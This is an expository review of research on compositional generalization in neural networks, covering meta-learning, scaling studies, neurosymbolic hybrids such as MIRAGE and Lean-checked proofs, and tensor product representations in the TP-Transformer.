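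This resemblance is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at roughly the human rate. They also compared models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model made the answers people gave (closer to zero is better). A symbolic model that was given the true rules and the same human biases scored −357.2, and the network scored −358.1, so the network explained people's behaviour on this task about as well as the symbolic model did. The network did clearly better on another task, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. It scored −693.1 and the symbolic model scored −1,008.5, although the network had been trained on other participants' guesses.

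A control network provides the best evidence that practice at combining made the difference. Lake and Baroni trained it on episodes in which the new instruction always matched one of the study examples, so it only had to copy. It scored −1,586.4 on the first task, far worse than the network that had practised combining.

On standard benchmarks, the same Transformer architecture had these error rates with and without meta-learning:

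| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

In COGS, a model must translate English sentences into their logical forms. For both benchmarks, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type, which requires a little knowledge of which words are interchangeable. The designer still supplies some structure, but through the training data rather than the network.

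The method had a 100% error rate on other parts of the same benchmarks, including SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training and three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni think the network succeeds when a new episode resembles the episodes it practised on, even if the question goes beyond that episode's study examples, and fails at kinds of generalization it hasn't practised. They think a better choice of episodes could help with length, since the network did handle longer outputs in the made-up languages. But someone would have to anticipate each kind of generalization and provide practice at it, which isn't necessary for a symbolic rule.

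### Pretraining as practice that nobody designed

Russin and colleagues argue that pretraining a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text is also a form of meta-learning, because text contains many small learning problems. A story may introduce an invented word and use it again a page later, or a program may define a function and then call it in a new combination. To predict what comes next, the model has to learn from the earlier text while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

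The network then learns in two ways. Its weights change slowly during training, and it also learns in its activations as it reads, which may generalize in ways that the first process does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore be right that adjusting connection weights has no tendency to produce systematic behaviour, but wrong about the network that results. A question that goes well beyond the examples in the context can still be a familiar kind of problem, because pretraining included many like it.

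*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes experiments that support the distinction. A meta-trained network could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Russin and colleagues report that both language models and meta-trained networks generalized much better on this task when they learned it in context than when they learned it through weight changes.

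They also describe tests of a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on SCAN. Given a few examples in context, it got only 16.7% right, but prompts that showed intermediate steps or arranged the examples from easy to hard raised this to 99.7%. So large a difference may suggest that the ability is fragile, but Russin and colleagues answer that people's performance also depends heavily on the instructions they get. A more specific worry is that prompts with worked steps may partly break the command down for the model. SCAN had also been public since 2018, so the model may have seen examples of it in training.

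If pretraining provides this practice, it has an advantage over designing the structure by hand. Specialized architectures have done well on SCAN and similar tests, but researchers have struggled to scale them up to tasks like language modelling. Russin and colleagues suggest that a strong bias may be harder to design than to learn from data.

### More data or more combinations

When Smolensky and colleagues published their proposal in 2022, it was reasonable to doubt that scale would solve compositional generalization. *-CFQ* (2020) had found that it remained hard at every training size, though more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues tested models that turn sentences into formal queries. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), larger ones mostly did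 no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. In-context learning improved with model size, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed it.

The most direct evidence for scale comes from a more recent paper, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which found that standard networks came to generalize over tasks with shared parts as data and model size increased. The result held for different ways of encoding the tasks, but only when training covered enough of the space of possible tasks.

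Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of more data separately from that of more combinations. They trained image-recognition networks on pictures with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. Each colour appeared with only some of the shapes in training, and they tested the networks on the remaining pairs. With three values per property and one training combination for each value, quadrupling the number of pictures hardly helped, and accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations did help, and accuracy on new ones exceeded 90% on most datasets once training covered at least three quarters of the possibilities. These conditions were favourable, because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to pick the best version of each network.

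They also looked at how the successful networks encoded the pictures. The vector for a red square was close to a sum of one vector for red and another for square. Such a sum is a compressed TPR with colour and shape as its roles, so ordinary training had produced roughly the kind of encoding that the neurocompositional program recommends. It is easy to see why this helps. If v stands for the vector of a picture and every picture's vector is exactly such a sum, then

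$$v(\text{blue circle}) = v(\text{blue square}) + v(\text{red circle}) - v(\text{red square})$$

because the vectors for red and square cancel out. Three combinations therefore determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that with encodings of this form, and vectors that are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations, whereas their networks needed about three quarters of the combinations to reach high accuracy.

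The gap between 20 and 75 overstates what a designer could save. The proof assumes a network that already encodes every picture as a sum, and covers only how many combinations a simple classifier must then be trained on. Most of the data in the experiments went into learning the encoding. A built-in bias could help with that step if a network that starts with separate roles learns such encodings from fewer combinations. Testing this requires a comparison with equally well-tuned ordinary networks.

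Studies of other kinds of network also suggest that varied training data helps with new combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the size of the dataset for models that generate images. When training covered 75% of the pairs of colour and shape, the models got both properties right for every remaining pair. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot always learned from one third of the possible commands, but the size of its vocabulary varied. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded at 85.1% of the commands it hadn't learned. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded at only 29%. The proportion of commands used in training can't explain this difference. The larger vocabulary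 gave the robot 60 commands to learn from instead of 16, and each word appeared in more combinations.

The effect of model size is less consistent. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that compositional reasoning improved steadily as Transformers got larger, but reasoning by analogy did not. *COGITAO* (2025), which tests combinations of visual transformations, found no noticeable gain from increasing two kinds of network from 1 million to 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers) when training on 100,000 examples. Since 25 million parameters is very small, this result is weak evidence about models with billions.

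With larger models, researchers have begun to build the variety into training deliberately. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to carry out tasks in simulated environments. It compared 1,000 training examples from single environments with 1,000 from joined environments. The joined environments raised the score on a banking test from 9.62 to 17.53 and on an office automation test from 12.83 to 33.33. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a model on chains built from 89 computer commands, leaving out 30 others. The model could also chain those 30, but less well, and accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. It still wrote each of the 30 correctly on its own, so the difficulty lay in combining them.

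The claim that scale is enough is therefore too simple, because more examples of the same combinations help little. Larger datasets usually contain more combinations too, which may be why scale has seemed to work. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset. Ten properties with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and no dataset will contain three quarters of those. Uselis and colleagues found that even LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, rarely or never includes pairs such as "melted apple". If language models still handle new combinations well, they must have acquired a bias that makes such coverage unnecessary. Pretraining as meta-learning is one explanation for this bias.

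### Mathematics in ordinary language

The achievements of the largest models are harder to interpret than controlled experiments, but they are the most impressive part of the case. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 newsletter post by a cognitive scientist, uses recent results in mathematics to defend the connectionist view. A language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. Another result settled the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80. According to the announcements, both results came from general-purpose language models. The models can't have memorized the answers, since no one knew them.

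The post also compares AI results from two years of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard working in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. The post takes this as evidence that removing strict symbolic structure helped. It may have, but the later system also had a year of other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect.

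According to the post, symbols are tools that people and networks learn to use with effort. Mathematicians write down equations because human reasoning is fallible without them, and with enough practice they can do some steps in their heads. The intuition that finds a proof isn't itself a symbol system. This would explain why professional mathematicians publish faulty proofs, which would be odd if their reasoning rested on reliable symbolic rules.

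These results count against anyone who expected in 2022 that advanced reasoning would require networks with deeper built-in structure. They don't show that compositional encodings are unnecessary. A new proof requires knowledge and long search as well as the ability to combine ideas, and nobody controlled which combinations appeared in the training data. Outsiders also don't know exactly how the models reached the results, and the models may have written programs or used symbolic solvers. The networks may also have learned compositional encodings for themselves, as the image networks of Uselis and colleagues did. In that case, the founders would be wrong only about the need to design those encodings.

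### What is left for symbols to explain

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, base an argument about the human mind on such successes. McCoy, a co-author, also helped found the neurocompositional program. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution.

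People's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly was long the main evidence that the mind uses symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks now do these things too. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If a system without built-in symbols can behave like this, the behaviour alone can't show that people have them. They conclude that symbolic theories need new evidence at the algorithmic level. They still find symbols useful at the computational level, because grammar and logic describe the problems that both people and networks learn to solve.

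They don't claim that networks match people. A misspelling or a change of tone can still alter how a language model responds to a dangerous request, so its behavior is not very systematic. They also accept that networks may implement symbolic systems internally.

The argument that training and scale are enough damages purely symbolic theories more than Smolensky's, because a network that learns to approximate a grammar fits his view of symbolic descriptions well. The remaining dispute is over whether the designer has to build compositional structure into the network or whether the network can learn it from training alone.

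### How much experience learning should take

The neurocompositional program has a good reply to this argument, which is that success with so much data leaves open its founders' claim that compositional structure makes learning efficient. Griffiths and colleagues supply most of the evidence. Large language models learn from trillions of words, while a person learns from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Even one trillion words is about 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Language models trained on human amounts of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which models still struggled to generalize after training on more language than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes.

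The models' training data also came from people who already used symbols. It includes code and mathematics as well as ordinary language, and developers sometimes use symbolic programs to check the models' reasoning during training. Griffiths and colleagues think this training is critical to the models' abilities. A defender of neurocompositional computing can add that people invented these symbol systems, so a network's success in learning them doesn't explain where the structure came from. This second reply is weaker than the one about quantity, because children also learn from people who use symbols.

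Advocates of meta-learning can respond that evolution may have given children some of what a network gets from pretraining. Russin and colleagues leave open how much comes from evolution and how much from learning within a lifetime. But if most of it comes from evolution, children are born with a strong bias toward compositional solutions, which is close to what the founders want to build into machines.

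Such a bias need not take the form of roles and fillers. Griffiths and colleagues describe work by McCoy and Griffiths in which meta-learning gave an ordinary network starting weights that let it learn simple formal languages from a few examples, with no change to its architecture. Efficient learning alone would therefore not show that a network needs explicit TPRs.

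## The case for separate symbolic and neural components

Proponents of neurocompositional computing and advocates of scale both expect one network to do the reasoning. A hybrid system instead divides the work between a neural network and a separate symbolic component, such as a logic solver or a planning program. The best-known defender of hybrid systems is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for combining the two since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He calls the approach neurosymbolic AI, although that name also covers designs without a separate symbolic part.

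### Exact variables and guarantees

*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) argues that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn poorly. Marcus wants AI to have explicit variables, and operations that apply to whatever value a variable takes, as algebra and computer code do. For example, the instruction "output x" works for any x, including values nobody has tried before.

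Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates what can happen without variables. He describes a simple layered network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but it typically answers 1110 when given 1111, and 0010 when given 0011. A person would see that the last digit should be copied like the others. But training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit feeding it, so the weights from the last input unit, which is always 0 during training, never change. The last output unit learns only to give 0. The unit that recognized "lock" only on the left failed for much the same reason.

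A network that applied the same weights to every digit would avoid this failure, and Marcus limits his claim to some architectures. The example therefore supports building in a mechanism that treats all positions alike, but that mechanism need not be a separate symbolic component.

A better reason for separation is that a symbolic component can guarantee that outputs obey a rule. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that networks compute probabilities over possible outcomes, some of which may violate a constraint. Suppose a learned scheduler places each of 200 bookings without a clash 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 18% of its schedules will contain a clash. A symbolic check will catch every clash, provided that someone wrote the rule correctly. Training the network to obey the rule is no substitute because, as Belle and Marcus concede,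 the network may still break a rule in its training objective or learn a different property from the one its designers intended.

Explicit rules also let engineers add expert knowledge without collecting examples of it. Engineers can read the rules to work out what the system will do, but how well this works depends on the rules, since a person can read any single line of a very long program and still not understand it as a whole.

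For Marcus, a hybrid architecture is only the first of four steps, along with large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and explicit internal models of the world. In one of his 2020 examples, the language model GPT-2 was given a prompt saying that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. When asked where the clothes were, it output "at my mom's house". A program with an explicit model would store the location and change it only when something moved the clothes. Marcus predicted that systems without explicit models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Later language models are far better than GPT-2, which counts against the prediction unless their improvement came from symbolic additions.

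### What counts as vindication

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, a post from April 2026, Marcus argues that Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He points to a 3,167-line component in its leaked source code, made largely of nested if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. But the leak shows only that Anthropic wrapped conventional code around a language model. Measuring how much that code contributes would require running the same model with and without it. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess", so it is also a poor example of rules that people can inspect.

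An experiment at Tufts University provides better evidence. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports that Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A neural network combined with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that neither had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the purely neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. As Marcus says, though, this system was purpose-built, and the puzzle has a few exact rules that suit a planner.

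Marcus uses "neurosymbolic" so broadly that his thesis is hard to refute. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet apply the term only when symbolic structures with well-defined meanings "participate directly in learning or inference". A planner that chooses a robot's moves clearly qualifies, but code that manages a model's output may not. Belle and Marcus describe AlphaFold, a protein-folding system, as differentiable, but they consider it close in spirit to the neurosymbolic approach because its design includes geometric constraints. By their standard, a network designed around TPRs would probably count too. Marcus's main disagreement with the neurocompositional program is over whether exact symbolic processing should have its own component.

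### A network that prepares work for a rule engine

A separate symbolic component needs an interface with the neural network. The computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that designers are building a "two-headed beast". Even if both components work reliably on their own, either can receive the wrong input from the other.

Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, describe a hybrid called MIRAGE. It pairs a small Transformer with an explicit rule engine. Take the command "walk twice after jump", which means to jump first and then walk two times:

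1. The engine extracts rules from demonstrations, such as "x twice" and "x after y", and ranks them so that "twice" comes before "after".
2. The Transformer receives the rules along with the command, and marks the part to deal with first, "walk twice".
3. The engine replaces that part with a placeholder, P, and records what P stands for. The command is now "P after jump".
4. The Transformer marks the remaining pattern, and the engine replaces that as well.
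5. The engine expands the placeholders to get the answer: jump, walk, walk.

MIRAGE's Transformer has only 1.19 million parameters and trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands. MIRAGE still scored 99.59% on SCAN overall. Lake and Baroni's meta-trained Transformer failed completely when commands required longer outputs than those in training. MIRAGE handles more deeply nested commands by making more passes, each a small, familiar step.

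The engine guarantees that "twice" works in the same way whatever it applies to, and that a placeholder keeps its content, but it can't detect when the Transformer marks the wrong part. The correct output for "walk after jump twice" is jump, jump, walk. If the Transformer marks "walk after jump" first, the engine will produce jump, walk, jump, walk, even though it applies every rule correctly. These errors also accumulate. A Transformer that is right 99% of the time on each pass completes five passes without a mistake only about 95% of the time.

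The extracted rules can be wrong too, and Noviello and colleagues found that performance depended critically on the quality of the rules. SCAN suits this design because its makers generated it from a small set of rules. Ordinary language also has idioms like "kick the bucket", where applying the rules correctly gives the wrong meaning.

Logic-LM, which Belle and Marcus describe, divides the work similarly but uses a large language model to translate a question from English into logical formulas. A symbolic solver then computes the answer. The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but the model may mistranslate an ambiguous sentence. For example, "every student read a book" might mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. If the model picks the wrong reading, the solver's answer may be wrong for the question that was asked.

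### A language model with an external checker

In the other common design, the language model does the reasoning and a symbolic tool checks the result. For mathematical proofs, that tool can be Lean, a formal language for mathematics. After a person or a model states the theorem in Lean, the language model proposes a proof, and Lean checks every step against the rules of logic. If a step fails, the system can try again as often as its budget allows, because a single accepted proof is enough. Belle and Marcus say that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof appears to work along these lines, with a language model guiding a search through formal proofs.

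The guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on the language model. Even a model that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 can produce a proof that can be trusted completely, assuming Lean itself works correctly. But Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A careless translator could obtain a valid proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction.

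The Olympiad system that reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language shows that a model can find difficult proofs without Lean. For such models, an external checker mainly adds assurance, and it saves people from checking each step.

Running code written by a model provides less assurance than checking a proof. The computer does exactly what the code specifies, but that may not be what the user wanted, and tests can miss errors in cases they don't include. In *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discuss a trial of GPT-4 with two external tools, one that let it write and run Python programs and one that let it call the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. Davis and another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, wrote 105 new science and mathematics problems for the trial.

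The tools made GPT-4 reliable at plain calculation but not at word problems. Sometimes it misinterpreted the question or chose the wrong formula, and once it assumed that the star Vega orbits the sun. Sometimes it did the arithmetic itself, incorrectly, instead of calling the tool. In a few cases the tool returned the right answer and GPT-4 misinterpreted or rejected it. These errors occurred outside the tool, so the tool's accuracy couldn't prevent them.

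Marcus and Davis could often locate the mistake because the system recorded every call to the tool, which is an advantage of having a visible boundary between the neural and symbolic components. The failure rates of a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often current models fail. But fixing most of these errors requires a language model that understands the question better, and the symbolic tool can't provide that understanding.

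### Symbols alone do not produce reasoning

Many designers of hybrid systems assume that once a network can turn an image into the right symbols, the ability to combine them will follow. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, April 2026) tested this assumption with pictures of logic puzzles such as Sudoku. Grounding means linking a symbol to what it stands for, such as the symbol 3 to images of a handwritten or printed 3.

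Their main network keeps a probability for every digit in every cell. It also has the puzzle's rules as logical formulas, whose truth can be anything from 0 to 1. If two statements have truth values a and b, the truth of "both" is

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Because these values change smoothly, the network can calculate which small shifts in the probabilities would satisfy the rules better. It makes those shifts, tentatively commits to digits and repeats the process. Training corrects it after every round. The comparison network uses the same kind of logic but goes from picture to solution in one step, and Shahid and Rothe call its training "grounding-only".

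Both networks recognized about 95% of the digits used in training. They differed greatly on three kinds of new combination:

| What was new | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Repeated reasoning | Grounding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 31 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Relations | Digits must differ | Arithmetic rules added | 52% | 22% |
| Chains of rules | Short deductions | Long deductions | 36% | 4% |

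Shahid and Rothe call this conclusive evidence that reasoning needs its own training objective. It isn't conclusive, because the successful network differed in its procedure as well as its objective. It could revise its answer over many rounds and got feedback on each one. The results do show that recognizing the symbols wasn't enough. They don't count against a hybrid with an exact solver, which doesn't have to learn how to combine the rules of Sudoku.

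The results for new digits, however, show a drawback of passing on only symbols. Neither network could name the digits 5 to 9, but in the successful network, images of different new digits still produced clearly separate vectors. According to Shahid and Rothe, this let it apply the rule that digits must differ even when it had the names wrong. An exact solver that receives only the names cannot use the differences between the vectors. If a network reads a 9 as a 4, whose vector is nearby, a row with a 4 and a 9 reaches the solver with two 4s, and the solver will find no solution.

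Designers can reduce the loss by passing on probabilities, as in DeepProbLog, where a network's outputs enter a logic program as uncertain facts. This helps when the network gives 4 and 9 similar probabilities, but less when it gives the wrong digit a high probability. Training the reasoning component only on correct symbols may also have drawbacks. In the same study, a third network that received the correct symbols directly and trained only on reasoning solved on average eight fewer of the 50 test puzzles than the network that learned both tasks together. Shahid and Rothe suspect that working with uncertain perceptions made the learned reasoning more robust.

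### The t in *petit ami*

Smolensky and colleagues object to separating neural and symbolic components, arguing that a hybrid is viable only if the compositional parts of cognition can be cleanly separated from the continuous parts. Even some researchers in neurosymbolic AI dislike the separation. Munawar, an IBM researcher, told Communications of the ACM that systems in which distinct neural and symbolic parts communicate are "not the right approach", and IBM has worked on networks whose units serve as both neural and symbolic elements.

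The founders' main example is the t in *petit ami*, which they analyze as partly at the end of the first word and partly at the start of the second. A TPR can encode this with a role halfway between the two positions. In a simplified version of the analysis, with invented numbers, *petit* ends in a t of strength 0.5, *ami* begins with a t of strength 0.09, and speakers pronounce a t only if the total strength exceeds 0.55. They therefore pronounce it in *petit ami*, where the total is 0.59, but not in *petit copain* or in *ami* alone. A discrete theory could cover these phrases by storing two forms of *petit* and a rule for choosing between them, but the founders claim that no single discrete theory covers the full range of such data. This is a bold claim, since it has to hold for theories that nobody has proposed yet, and the analysis behind it is by members of their own group.

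Even if they are right, the example rules out less than they suggest. An ordinary program could store each t with its position and strength, add the strengths and compare the total with the threshold. Smolensky could fairly reply that this program's structures are already continuous, so it no longer keeps the two principles separate. If a network learned the strengths and a program added them, the neural and symbolic components would split the processing of a single speech sound. That would be odd as a theory of the mind, but it could work well as software.

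Many engineering tasks also have clearer boundaries than human cognition does. A step in a proof either follows or it doesn't, and a Sudoku cell holds one digit. The evidence from French phonology is no reason to avoid a separate solver for these tasks, so the founders' condition for a viable hybrid is too strict unless the hybrid is meant to model human cognition.

The objection has more force against Marcus's larger ambition, an AI as flexible as an ordinary adult. He can't dismiss evidence about people as irrelevant, because he argues from human cognition himself. People build internal models of the world and base decisions on them, and he thinks AI must do something similar. But a machine could keep track of the world using encodings quite different from people's. The liaison example concerns the form of people's encodings, which a machine has less reason to copy.

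To turn their objection into an engineering argument, the founders would need a practical task where structure comes in degrees and a network with graded structure outperforms a well-built hybrid. Translating everyday language into formulas is a plausible candidate. Marcus and Davis found many errors in that translation, but they attributed them to misunderstanding and missing knowledge, not to anything like a partly filled position in a structure.

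Neurocompositional networks don't replace the external checker either. Smolensky proved that a designer can choose weights that compute certain symbolic functions exactly, and other researchers have compiled symbolic programs into Transformers, but weights learned from examples come with no proof that they compute the intended function. An engineer who needs verified results can attach Lean to a neurocompositional network as easily as to any other, because Lean checks only the finished proof that the network outputs.

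## Do networks with explicit roles and fillers generalize better?

A network that builds tensor product representations (TPRs) can encode a word the same way wherever it appears, but the rest of the network may not use this consistency, so experiments have to test whether it does. The simplest is a copying task that Smolensky and colleagues describe in their 2022 article. A network reads and encodes a sequence of five digits, such as 3, 9, 7, 4, 7, then has to output them in the same order.

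They withheld from training every sequence that had a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, a 3 in third place, a 4 in fourth place, or a 5 in fifth place. The example above was withheld because it has a 4 in fourth place. During training, a network receives 4 in every other position and other digits in fourth place, but never a 4 in fourth place, so copying the withheld sequences requires compositional generalization.

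Smolensky and colleagues trained 100 long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), 100 ordinary Transformers and 100 NECSTransformers to copy sequences. LSTMs read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running memory forward, while NECSTransformers have attention layers that build TPRs. None of the LSTMs learned to copy every possible sequence perfectly, but about a third of the Transformers and over two thirds of the NECSTransformers did. All three types eventually reached 100% on familiar kinds of sequences, but the NECSTransformer needed about a tenth as many training examples.

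The same combinations were withheld from every network, and with 100 networks of each type, lucky starting weights can't explain a gap between one third and two thirds. Size might explain some of the gap, because building TPRs adds a matrix of weights to every attention head, so a NECSTransformer with otherwise identical settings is larger. The article doesn't report the networks' sizes or how much tuning each type received.

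The pass mark also makes the difference look bigger than it is. With ten digits there are 100,000 possible sequences, and a network fails whether it gets ten of them wrong or half of them. The LSTMs got steadily worse as more digits appeared in unfamiliar positions. They tended to swap neighbours, giving 3, 9, 4, 7, 7 for the example above, which moves the 4 to a position it had occupied in training. Both kinds of Transformer showed little decline, so the extra structure mattered mainly for eliminating the last few errors, which is valuable if one wants a reliable system.

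The test is also mild, because it withholds only five of the 50 possible pairs of ten digits and five positions. Training covered nine tenths of the pairs, whereas three quarters of the combinations was usually enough for the image networks of Uselis and colleagues. Withholding most of the pairs would show more clearly what the roles contribute. An ordinary Transformer also has some help, because its input for each digit is the sum of a vector for the digit and a vector for its position.

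Even so, up to a third of the NECSTransformers failed to learn a rule that fits in one line of code. Explicit roles made the right solution more likely but did not guarantee it, as Fodor and McLaughlin would have predicted.

### Binding a role to what attention gathers

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues introduced the NECSTransformer under the name TP-Transformer in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019). The model changes one step of ordinary attention.

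In an ordinary attention head, the network multiplies the vector x<sub>i</sub> of each symbol by three learned matrices to get a query q<sub>i</sub>, a key k<sub>i</sub> and a value v<sub>i</sub>. (It also adds learned constants, which don't matter here.) The weight of the link from symbol j to symbol i depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

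Here d is the number of entries in each query. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. If there are two symbols to choose from and their scores inside the exponential are 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then gathers the same weighted sum as before, with v<sub>j</sub> in place of Vx<sub>j</sub>:

$$f_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

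An ordinary Transformer multiplies this sum by one more learned matrix and adds up the results from all the heads. The TP-Transformer treats the sum as a filler. Each head also computes a role vector r<sub>i</sub> from x<sub>i</sub>, using a fourth learned matrix, and binds the filler to it before the heads are combined:

$$o_i = \sum_h W_h \left( f_i^h \odot r_i^h \right)$$

The index h runs over the heads, and W<sub>h</sub> is the last matrix of head h. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so (1, 2) ⊙ (1, −1) = (1, −2). Training adjusts the fourth matrix along with the others. Researchers don't specify the roles beforehand, so they have to work out afterwards what the roles correspond to.

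Multiplying matching entries compresses the tensor product by keeping only the diagonal of its grid. With the vectors used earlier, lock = (1, 2), able = (3, 1), L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1), the pair [lock able] becomes

$$(1, 2) + (3, -1) = (4, 1)$$

while [able lock] becomes

$$(3, 1) + (1, -2) = (4, -1)$$

The compressed encoding still distinguishes the two orders, but exact unbinding is no longer possible because two numbers can't determine the four numbers in the two fillers. For example, the fillers (2, 2) on the left and (2, 1) on the right also give (4, 1).

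Schlag and colleagues compressed the product because training with the full grid was infeasible on so large a dataset. Each head in their network works with vectors of 64 numbers, so the full grid would have 4,096 entries. They argue that the loss can be small because the matrices that produce the fillers and roles are learned, so training can turn both sets of vectors until the products that matter most fall on the diagonal. This works as long as 64 such products capture most of the variation in the grid. They expected the full product to do better still, once hardware made it feasible.

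Their argument for roles concerns nested expressions. Take (a/b)/(c/d), and strip the Transformer down to one attention head per layer with no other processing. In the first layer, suppose a gathers information from b, and c gathers information from d. In the next layer, another symbol gathers equally from a and c. It receives a mixture of all four vectors, and the part that came from b and d is proportional to

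$$V b + V d$$

where V is the value matrix. It would have received the same sum if a had gathered from d, and c from b, which is the structure of (a/d)/(c/b). With role vectors r<sub>a</sub> and r<sub>c</sub>, the two cases contribute

$$V b \odot r_a + V d \odot r_c \quad\text{and}\quad V d \odot r_a + V b \odot r_c$$

and these generally differ.

Schlag and colleagues concede that the multiple heads and the nonlinear processing between attention layers in real Transformers could also distinguish the cases. They say only that it is uncertain how an ordinary network would separate them cleanly. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect an advantage, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

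### A few points on mathematics problems

Schlag and colleagues tested the design on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains computer-generated problems in 56 categories, from arithmetic to calculus and probability. The network reads a question character by character and must output the exact answer. They trained it on 120 million problems. One test set contains new problems of the same kinds, and another contains harder ones, such as problems with larger numbers or more terms.

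| Network | Weights | Training steps | Same kinds of problem | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of the dataset's makers | 30 million | 500,000 | 76.00% | 50.00% |
| Transformer, retrained | 44.2 million | 1,000,000 | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 1,000,000 | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 1,000,000 | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 1,000,000 | 79.02% | 54.71% |

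The full TP-Transformer beat the earlier record on the first test set by about 5.9 points. An ordinary Transformer, made larger and trained for longer, beat that record by 3.5 points. The TP-Transformer scored 2.4 points higher than this ordinary Transformer, but it also had 4.9 million more weights.

Version B provides the fairest comparison because it has slightly fewer weights than the retrained Transformer. It scored 1.0 point higher on problems like those in training and 1.2 points lower on harder ones. Version C has about a third fewer weights than the retrained Transformer, yet it came within 0.5 points of it on problems like those in training and scored 1.4 points higher on the harder ones. The researchers removed these weights from the processing that follows attention in each layer. The roles may have made up for the missing weights, but an ordinary Transformer might also have lost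 little from the same cut, and the researchers didn't test one.

The harder problems come closer to testing compositional generalization, and the scores on them follow no clear pattern. The smallest TP-Transformer did best and the middle-sized one did worst. The scores are given without their spread over repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The gains look larger in Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols*, which announced that the TP-Transformer had raised the record from 76% to 84%. But the network that reached 84% was also larger and trained for much longer (1.7 million steps), so the improvement can't be attributed to the roles alone.

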